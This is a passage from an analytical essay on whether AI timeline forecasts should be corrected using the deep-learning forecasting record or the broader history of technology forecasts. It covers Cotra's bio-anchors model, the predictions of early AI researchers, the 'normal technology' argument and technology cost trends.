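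One way to avoid double correction is to compare past outcomes with the forecaster's present habits. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets* (2026) does this for a model that makes weekly forecasts about a stock index. It shifts the log-odds of each forecast by subtracting the average log-odds of the model's forecasts so far and adding the log-odds of how often the event has happened since 1990. If the model's forecasts match that long-run frequency on average, the shift is zero. This rule is hard to apply to AI milestones because most happen only once and have no long-run frequency.

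A simpler remedy is to use only the errors forecasters have made since they last adjusted, though this leaves few cases, and the direction of the errors may differ between groups. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of AI forecasts, found that the predictions it checked about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025, mostly overestimated progress. Its sample is not random, because people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive soon. For a forecaster in that group, applying the ratio of 0.375 would make an existing error worse.

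## What is the case for using the deep-learning record?

A forecaster who uses only the deep-learning record to correct new AI forecasts will usually move them earlier. Supporters can argue that old AI forecasts closely resemble new ones, that the errors in the old forecasts have a known cause, and that the same forecasters made different errors about other technologies.

### Similarity

The argument from similarity assumes that people who answer similar questions tend to make similar errors, and that a new AI forecast has more in common with old AI forecasts than with forecasts about spacecraft or medicine. For example, the expert panel's date of 2030 for eight-hour software tasks concerns a measured score, like the forecasts for MATH and SWE-bench Verified. Some of the forecasters are also the same, such as Ajeya Cotra, who has published AI forecasts since 2020. If both assumptions hold,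 Reichenbach's rule selects the deep-learning record because it is the narrower class.

But the rule also requires reliable statistics, and the errors on benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU weren't independent. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The forecasts described so far include 13 test results that have come due: two from Steinhardt's 2021 contest, two from his own 2022 forecasts, four from the 2022 tournament (counting the Olympiad) and five from the survey at the end of 2024. If the correlation is 0.5, these 13 count as fewer than two independent cases, and adding a thousand more would not raise that number above two. If it is 0.2, they count as about four. Nobody has measured the correlation,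 but it is unlikely to be small, because the same few companies were trying to beat these benchmarks.

A supporter of using the deep-learning record can reply that the general record has the same weakness, because Kahn and Wiener made all 100 of their forecasts in one book, with one view of the future. But this only shows that both records are less reliable, and Reichenbach gave no advice for choosing between two unreliable reference classes.

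It helps more that the AI forecasts come from different years. Repeated underprediction in 2021 and 2022 is enough to suspect that forecasters were biased then, but not enough to determine how far to adjust a forecast today.

### Mechanism: Cotra's forecast of transformative AI

Knowing why past forecasts were wrong can make up for having only a few cases. An engineer who finds that a gauge has a bent needle doesn't need hundreds of wrong readings to know whether the next one will be too high or too low. If forecasters underpredicted AI progress because they underestimated how fast its inputs were growing, and they still make that mistake, their new forecasts will underpredict progress too.

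Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy is the best case for examining this argument because she wrote down every input. She wanted to know when AI would become transformative, meaning that it would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her proxy, as she explained to Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), was the date when somebody could afford the computation to train a single model capable of this.

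Cotra first estimated how much computation training a transformative model would take with 2020 methods. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one step of arithmetic. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times as large, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

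The amount of training was much less certain. Epoch AI, in *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), lists the six estimates, or anchors, that Cotra combined:

| Anchor | Basis | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
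| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

A feedback time is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

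She then estimated how quickly this much computation would become affordable. She expected that, from 2025 on, better algorithms would double the efficiency of training every two to three years and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. These assumptions gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and about an 8% chance of a date before 2030.

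### What happened to the inputs

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through larger amounts of computation. It attributes her late date to underestimating the growth of effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. By its figures, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times. She came close on spending and prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient.

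Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 model AlexNet, and found that the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not yet work on one directly, as they can on a narrow test such as image recognition. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that many readers would want to change it.

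More of the error in Cotra's forecast came from her source than from her caution. Hernandez and Brown's rate, a halving every 16 months, is equivalent to growth of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 32%, which accounts for roughly 30% of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The other 70% is the gap between Hernandez and Brown's rate and the actual one. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while many remained for the most advanced models. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) had already asked whether she should switch to a doubling every year, which would have been much closer to the actual rate.

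A simplified version of her model shows how much these rates matter. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The anchor with the most weight requires 3 × 10³⁴, so the gap is about 11.5 powers of ten. The wait is the gap divided by yearly growth, with both in powers of ten:

wait = log₁₀(3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 10²³) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Growth rates used | Effective compute each year | Wait from 2020 | Date |
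|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates from 2025 on | × 2.5 | 29 years | 2049 |
| Actual growth in computation, her rate for algorithms | × 4.8 | 17 years | 2037 |
| Her rates for computation, actual rate for algorithms | × 5.6 | 15 years | 2035 |
| Actual rates for both | × 10.7 | 11 years | 2031 |

This exaggerates her error about computation, because she expected it to grow faster before 2025 than afterwards. It also shows why a wrong growth rate throws the forecast off so much. At her rates, a tenfold error in the computation required would move the date by only two and a half years. She had allowed for requirements spanning 22 powers of ten but gave the growth rates single values. About two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that this made the model overconfident.

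Astral Codex Ten also cites a recalculation by John Crox as evidence that correct inputs give a date of about 2030. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) only partly supports this. He used a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which includes AI's contribution to AI research. The online version of that model gave 2040 for AI that could do all economically valuable work. When Crox put in the measured growth rates, the date moved to late 2034.

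To reach 2030, Crox also cut the computation required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He reasoned that 2024 systems could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so they must be further along than Davidson had assumed. He admits that this percentage is hard to establish and calls the lower computation requirement the more debatable of his two changes. He estimates that the other change, faster inputs, accounts for about half of the move from 2040 to 2030.

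Besides, 2030 is only a forecast. Cotra's date looks late because most forecasters now expect an earlier one, but nobody can count it as an underprediction until transformative AI arrives. Her forecasts of the inputs can already be checked. She underpredicted algorithmic progress, though researchers still disagree about its exact speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. A December 2025 post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests a far higher rate for catching up with existing models.

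### Correcting the input instead

A forecaster who knows what caused an error has a reason not to use the track record to adjust a new forecast. Cotra could replace her estimated rate of algorithmic progress with a better one, and the new date would need no further correction for that error.

Doing both would count the mistake twice. Her original wait was 30 years, from 2020 to 2050. Multiplying it by the Olympiad ratio of 0.375 gives 11 years, or 2031, which happens to be the date the simplified model gives with the actual growth rates. Multiplying those 11 years by 0.375 again gives about four, which would put transformative AI in 2024.

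The best reply is that forecasters can fix only the inputs they know to be wrong. In January 2026, for example, Cotra forecast how long a software task AI could manage by the end of the year. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that she started from about five hours and remembered the trend since 2019 as two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR first put at about 14.5 hours. METR corrected this in March to about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

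She knew she had underpredicted before, but she still made too small an allowance for it. A larger general correction would have helped, but so would a more recent trend, which she had available. The trend since 2024 gave 43 hours and the trend for 2025 alone gave 54, both above the 40 hours she had treated as a high estimate. She later thought she should have extended the previous year's trend instead of the previous seven years'.

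A general correction is therefore most useful for forecasts given without their reasoning. Survey respondents who name a year seldom say what growth they assumed, so nobody can replace the faulty assumption, and the only basis for correcting their forecasts is their past errors.

Even then, the direction isn't certain. Cotra told Filan that earlier compute-based forecasts, by Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among others, expected human-level AI too soon, mostly between 2010 and 2030. They asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap, but left out the cost of finding the right program to run on it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra included the cost of finding the program but made a different error in the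 opposite direction.

Modellers still revise their forecasts in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects AI to help less with the research before that point. Forecasters also don't underestimate every input. The Metaculus forecasters whom Prieto studied overestimated growth in computing power.

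The cause also has to last, and Crox expects training compute to keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of data centres.

### Discrimination between technologies

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little from AI and too much from climate technology. A correction based on their pooled errors would average these two opposite biases and correct neither.

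The harm from pooling depends on the other forecasts in the pool. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters gave a probability of 9.3% to the MATH result that occurred. The shift of −2.4 in log-odds from Kahn and Wiener's list would have cut this to 0.9%, while the assumed shift of +1 for AI would have raised it to 22%. A pool whose early and late errors balanced exactly would have left the forecast at 9.3%, wasting the information that AI forecasts tend to be too low.

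The weakness of this argument is that it relies on one group of 169 people, who made their forecasts within five months and whose results cover about three years. The AI results reflect one wave of language models, and the climate results come from two young industries. A 2016 tournament with questions about driverless cars might have produced the opposite result for AI.

Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's also found that accuracy depended on the subject, which makes it less likely that the 2022 result was specific to those forecasters. But these studies separate computing from machinery, and AI includes both. They give a reason to treat a forecast about a language model differently from one about a hydrogen plant, but also from one about a household robot, even if the robot learns by the same methods.

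### A class drawn in hindsight

People speak of a deep-learning era because deep learning succeeded. In 2012 it was one approach among several, and if it had stalled in 2015, few people would now keep a separate record of forecasts about it. Judging fund managers only by the funds still open is a similar mistake, because the failed funds are missing from the sample. Any set of forecasts grouped around a successful method will tend to include cases where progress exceeded expectations.

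The starting date is less of a problem than this suggests, because nearly all the scored AI forecasts date from 2016 or later. A list of every scored forecast of an AI test result, whatever the year or the method, would contain almost the same forecasts.

Counting only test scores matters far more. Driverless cars also rely on deep learning, and the executives' forecasts about them belong in the deep-learning record under any definition based on dates or methods. Forecasters underpredicted eight of the 13 test results, overpredicted one and were close on four. Adding the 18 driverless-car forecasts that Brooks marked as failures changes the count to 19 overpredictions and eight underpredictions.

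That reversal is as fragile as the original count, because 18 forecasts about one technology are no more independent than 13 about language models. If the car forecasts count as one case and the test-score forecasts as another, the record has one error in each direction. Slow progress in household robots would add another error in the same direction as the car forecasts.

If the new forecast is about a test score, someone could still defend comparing it with past test-score forecasts without knowing how those turned out. They concern the same kind of quantity, have definite answers on fixed dates, and can come true without anyone licensing a vehicle, building a factory or persuading customers. A forecaster could have given all these reasons in 2012. The same reasons would rule out using test-score forecasts to correct a forecast about driverless taxis, and they offer little support for using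 test-score forecasts to correct a date for transformative AI, which Cotra defined by economic growth.

A stricter check is to fix the class at some past date and see whether its errors predicted later ones. If someone had defined it in July 2022, after the first MATH and MMLU results, they would have expected forecasters to keep underpredicting test scores. Of the 11 results since then, six were underpredictions, one was an overprediction and four were close. The class passes this check, but mostly because of the 2022 tournament, where all four results were underpredictions. Only two of the seven results from Steinhardt's second round and the survey at the end of 2024 were underpredictions.

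## What is the case for using the general technology record?

The scored AI test results come from a few years and mostly concern language models, so they are a weak basis for correcting forecasts about events decades away. The general technology record is larger and older, and its supporters would use it to push the dates in bold AI forecasts later. They can point to its varied cases, the failure of early predictions about AI, and the decades that past technologies took to spread.

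### Many technologies and many forecasters

An average error is more reliable when it comes from many independent cases. The general record covers spacecraft, medicines, weapons and computers, and its forecasters worked in different decades for different employers, so no single surprise can explain most of their errors. If people misjudge AI for much the same reasons they misjudge other technologies, such as forgetting how many things can go wrong, the general record gives the best estimate of how far off an AI forecast will be.

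The formula for correlated cases shows how much this variety could help. With a correlation of 0.2, the 13 AI test results count as about four independent cases. Suppose each of Mullins's 16 documents supplied eight of her 128 technology forecasts, with a correlation of 0.2 within each document and none between documents. Each document's forecasts would then count as about 3.3 independent cases, and the whole set as about 53. Assuming no correlation between documents is generous, because people who wrote about the future in the 1960s read one another. But even if every pair of the 128 forecasts had a correlation of 0.05, the set would still count as about 17 independent cases.

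The general technology record contains many cases, but they don't clearly show whether forecasts should be moved earlier or later. The record mixes novelists' asides with the work of engineering panels, and both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that events came earlier than forecast as often as later. Good evidence is also scarce. Karnofsky writes on his blog Cold Takes that he looked "pretty far and wide" for systematic studies of futurists' accuracy and found little.

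Supporters can reply that the direction becomes clear once they count the events that never happened. Fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations arrived by 2000, and most of the RAND experts' events had still not happened half a century later. This is a good reply for forecasts that a bold new technology will exist by a certain year, such as a robot that can look after an elderly person at home by 2035, but a poor one for forecasts of a score on an existing test, where current systems have already made part of the progress needed.

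If we accept this reply, the record also loses much of the independence that made it attractive, because the overpredictions come largely from a few sources, including Kahn and Wiener's book, the RAND study, Heinlein and Kurzweil. The evidence for moving forecasts later is therefore closer to a handful of cases than to hundreds.

### AI looked exceptional before

Anyone who leaves AI out of the technology record must believe that AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that matters for forecasting. Some AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed this. They had seen machines do things that only people had done before, and they expected far too much. Supporters of the general record conclude that today's researchers could be making the same mistake.

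AI research began with an overprediction. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer studying how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in that time. McCarthy recalled in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than they had thought. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dartmouth among its five case studies. The proposal set out a task, a staff and a schedule, so it may be closer to the case of Kahneman's textbook team than to Kahn and Wiener's list.

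Bolder predictions followed. In a separate study of old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original texts:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be the world chess champion | Within 10 years |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, give or take a factor of 1.5 in the wait |
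| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | Within 20 years |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines that design ever better machines | 1978 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | A machine far more intelligent than any person | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

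Simon also claimed in his 1957 talk that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". His chess forecast is the easiest to score. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the forecast instead of ten, so the signed error was +30 years and the time ratio was 4. Good, a mathematician, kept changing his date. His central forecast was 20 years ahead in 1959, 16 years ahead in 1962 and 24 years ahead in 1970.

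Some of the famous lines sound less extreme in context. After the sentence about "any work that a man can do", Simon explained that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face dealings with others. Minsky's 1961 remark was about what "may" happen, so Mullins would have left it out. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. He denied saying it, and the article was careless elsewhere, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

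### How many people shared the optimism?

Muehlhauser puts the peak of the enthusiasm between 1956 and 1973 and found that it was far from universal. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, perhaps because sceptics had less reason to write about the subject. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to convince John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers. Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see Minsky win his bets.

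In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field estimated when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. Most of them therefore didn't share Simon's timetable. But the 20-to-50-year range ended in 2022, and few people would say that computers had reached adult human intelligence by then. On that reading, more than half of the respondents expected it too early.

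After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a near-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn one another about inflated expectations. There was therefore one clear wave of overprediction about human-level AI, although people often assume there were several.

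Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thinks he might have if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40 hours, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the methods then in use. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. If he is right, a careful forecaster in 1965 could have avoided the error by studying the arguments, without consulting any reference class.

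### Always about twenty years away

The best-known collection of later AI forecasts comes from the Singularity Institute, which studied risks from AI. Its researchers gathered 257 predictions published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Armstrong used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, the year given for a 50% chance when there was one, and the median expert's estimate when the source was a group. Some cases needed judgement, because "within thirty years" could mean a range with a midpoint of 15 years or a deadline of 30.

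The most common range was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

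Their paper also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but that finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had shared their data.

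The predicted dates still clustered after the correction. Armstrong regrouped the predictions by field and found that 36% of them gave dates between 10 and 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among people working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else.

The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion. In an edited version of the data, AI Impacts (2015) found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts he examined came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by futurists who mostly knew one another through mailing lists, and 23 by people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

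The errors could also go in only one direction, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. An illustration shows why this matters for a correction. Suppose people always say "twenty years", and human-level AI arrives in 2035:

| Forecast made | Forecast date | Actual wait | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1980 | 75 years | 3.75 |
| 1980 | 2000 | 55 years | 2.75 |
| 2000 | 2020 | 35 years | 1.75 |
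| 2015 | 2035 | 20 years | 1 |
| 2025 | 2045 | 10 years | 0.5 |

If forecasters always predict human-level AI in twenty years and it arrives in 2035, their forecasts start out too short, become more accurate, and end up too long. Multiplying the 2025 forecast by the 1960 ratio of actual to predicted time would turn 20 years into 75, when the right answer was ten. If human-level AI arrived in 2100 instead, the corrected forecast of 75 years would be exactly right. The old forecasts are good evidence that "twenty years" is often a guess, but they don't show whether today's guess is too short or too long.

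### Did the early forecasters lack something we have?

The obvious objection to comparing today's forecasters with Simon and Minsky is that those two had no measured trend in what AI could do. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. Forecasters today can extrapolate from years of benchmark scores, and this kind of method predicted timing best in the study by Fye and colleagues.

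Supporters of the general record can answer that a trend helps only if it measures the thing being forecast. Many early researchers thought that a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Computers became great at chess without becoming generally intelligent. By 1982 *Fortune* was warning of the "first-step fallacy", in which people treat an early success on something simple as a sign that a useful thinking machine will follow.

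Later forecasters were sometimes wrong too, even when they had a measured trend to extend. Muehlhauser's study mentions only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the growth of computing power. That growth continued, but Moravec's date of 2010 was still too early.

The objection holds for forecasts of next year's test scores, because the trend and the forecast are about the same quantity. It is much weaker for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because someone who extends METR's time-horizon trend to 2035 still has to decide what length of horizon counts as human-level ability, which no trend can determine.

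### From a working system to a changed economy

People care about AI largely because of what it may do to jobs, growth and safety, and those effects depend on how people use it. Past technologies, even very powerful ones, spread slowly. If AI faces the same obstacles, its effects will also come slowly, however quickly its test scores rise.

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to have large effects. They think the economic and social transformation will take decades because AI methods, the products based on them, and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds. In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, building a better language model is invention,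 turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They restated it in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new model shouldn't change anyone's mind about their view, whether it is disappointing or impressive. They expected the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like" that of 2025. Many of the obstacles they describe are institutional. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

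Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of a forecaster who was right about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario of the years to 2026. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Radiology is another case of rapid use without the expected effect. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton predicted their replacement.

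By 2026 the best test was software, where companies had adopted AI fastest. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said that AI already wrote most code but the number of employed software engineers was still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before. He divides software work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and answering for its faults. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other two parts have expanded to fill it. He still expected the wider transformation to take decades. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists a June 2026 essay with a firmer title, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

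A critic can draw the opposite lesson from the same figures. AI came to write most code within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, which is very fast for a new tool. AI companies' revenue also grew faster in 2025 than even bullish forecasts had predicted. On this evidence, a forecaster who expected AI to follow the slow pace of earlier technologies would have been wrong about its use in software but, so far, right about its effect on employment.

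Adoption may look slower outside software. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel told a conference of historians in November 2026 that people were taking up generative AI in a "totally normal" way. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the published version of his remarks, he explains that most people wait until they have seen a tool work for others. He thinks AI is already useful for historical research, so his point is about how people learn to use a tool, not about the tool's quality.

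Other critics dispute the comparison itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow transformation can still be completely different in kind from earlier ones. That may be true, but it hardly affects a correction to a date, which depends only on speed. theahura (2026) raises a more serious challenge in *AI is not a normal technology*, and thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. If it does, it could take over some of the work of adoption that slowed electricity. Mounk similarly suggested that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as laws and the need for someone to be accountable.

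Even if they are right about the speed, forecasts don't necessarily need correcting. Their argument gives a base rate for how long technologies take to spread, much as Seymour Fox told Kahneman how long textbooks take to write, but it doesn't show that forecasters expect faster adoption than that. Someone who already allows 30 years for AI to transform the economy has no reason to add more, while someone who allows three should probably add a lot.

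The argument does limit how much good news about capabilities should move an economic forecast. Suppose AI will be able to do a certain job in five years, and employers will need another 20 to reorganise around it. Halving the five-year wait, as the deep-learning record might suggest, shortens the total only from 25 years to 22.5.

### Experts who expected too little

The general record also contains famous underpredictions. In the early 1960s Arthur C. Clarke described "failures of nerve," in which an expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. One of his examples was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued around 1900 that no combination of known materials and machinery could produce a practical flying machine.

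The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have used stories like these to warn against relying on experts who think a technology is far away. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi considered a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, which gives his forecast a signed error of −48 years and a time ratio of 0.04.

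In a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, Michael Aird says he thinks these cases are useful evidence, but weaker than they look. Rutherford may not have given his real opinion, because he had a reason to draw attention away from a dangerous idea. A forecast can also change what happens, and a report of Rutherford's speech set Szilard thinking. Fermi's "remote possibility" meant about 10%, and one in ten events given that chance should happen even if the forecasts are good.

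Aird suspects that the choice of cases is the bigger problem. People remember these forecasts because they were so wrong, and he would learn more from the same cases if someone had picked them at random. The objection applies equally to the other side, since writers keep quoting Simon's and Minsky's forecasts for the same reason.

Despite his doubts about AI, Shannon wrote in 1963 that people's predictions are usually "far too conservative" because they extend the past in a straight line, while science tends to grow exponentially. He added that people also miss sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

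Muehlhauser saw both kinds of error in the many old predictions he read. His impression, given in *Futurism's Track Record*, is that informed opinion almost always greatly underrates what will become technically possible. Futurists judge what is possible much better, but they often expect it too soon, and like everyone else they are bad at predicting social consequences and which inventions will sell. If he is right, the direction of the correction depends on who made the forecast. An economist who thinks AI will never do most office work should take the possibility more seriously, while an enthusiast who expects it by 2029 should choose a later date.

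Muehlhauser presents these as impressions and says that a systematic survey would be better. One commenter on his post, citing a book on failed predictions, thought that overpredictions were the more common error. Another thought it worse that futurists had failed to predict things like home computers and the web at all. Someone replied that a 1946 science-fiction story had described something very like them. When nobody has yet built a technology, Muehlhauser judges its feasibility partly by whether informed opinion has been moving towards thinking it feasible. He thinks the sceptics of 1955 were probably wrong about human-level AI, but that judgement relies on later experts, who could also be mistaken.

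## Can a forecaster use a class in between, or combine the two?

A forecaster can use a class between AI alone and technology in general, such as technologies that have become cheaper at fairly steady rates for decades. Solar panels, batteries and computer chips belong to this class, and so does the computation that AI runs on. Forecasts about these technologies are more numerous than AI forecasts, and they resemble AI forecasts more than forecasts about hibernation or flying cars do. A forecaster can also combine the AI record with the general record, weighting each by how much evidence it contains.

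### Technologies with steady trends

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* attributes the success of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts to a trend already visible in 1967. The trend also reinforced itself, because cheaper computers made experiments cheaper, so more people could try out improvements, some of which lowered prices again. If this explanation is right, forecasters should also do well with technologies outside computing whose costs have fallen for a long time.

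Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. They had between 10 and 39 years of data on the cost and production of each one. They pretended to be at some past date, fitted a formula to the data up to then, and compared its forecasts with what followed. Two of the best formulas were:

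Moore's law: cost = *a* × e^(−*mt*)

Wright's law: cost = *b* × (cumulative production)^(−*k*)

Under Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law did slightly better at long horizons, but the difference was small because production usually grew exponentially, which makes the two laws equivalent. For example, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, the price of a battery pack falls 28% with each doubling of production, and production grows 60% a year. At that rate, production doubles about every 18 months, so the price falls about 20% a year.

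Bill Gates once said that exponential improvement is rare and that computing had confused people about this. Nagy and colleagues found that the other technologies they studied also improved exponentially, though products such as beer improved much more slowly than computers.

Even a steady trend leaves a lot of uncertainty about dates. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11. At the pace they expected, being off by a factor of two in cost means being off by about six years in date, and a factor of five means about 15 years.

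Nagy and colleagues measured how large the errors were, not whether costs ended up above or below the forecasts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) provide evidence on direction in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies whose costs experts had forecast, they used Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from earlier data, then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer.

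Yet both methods underpredicted progress. The median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to the research centre CMCC's account of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead, so the long horizons of the older technology record can't explain the difference in direction.

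Forecasts for wind power and batteries erred the same way. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted in 2015. For batteries, a curve fitted to 1,100 expert forecasts reached about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the actual price got there in 2024, a signed error of −26 years. The size of this error may be misleading, because when a forecast curve flattens, a small error in price becomes a large error in date.

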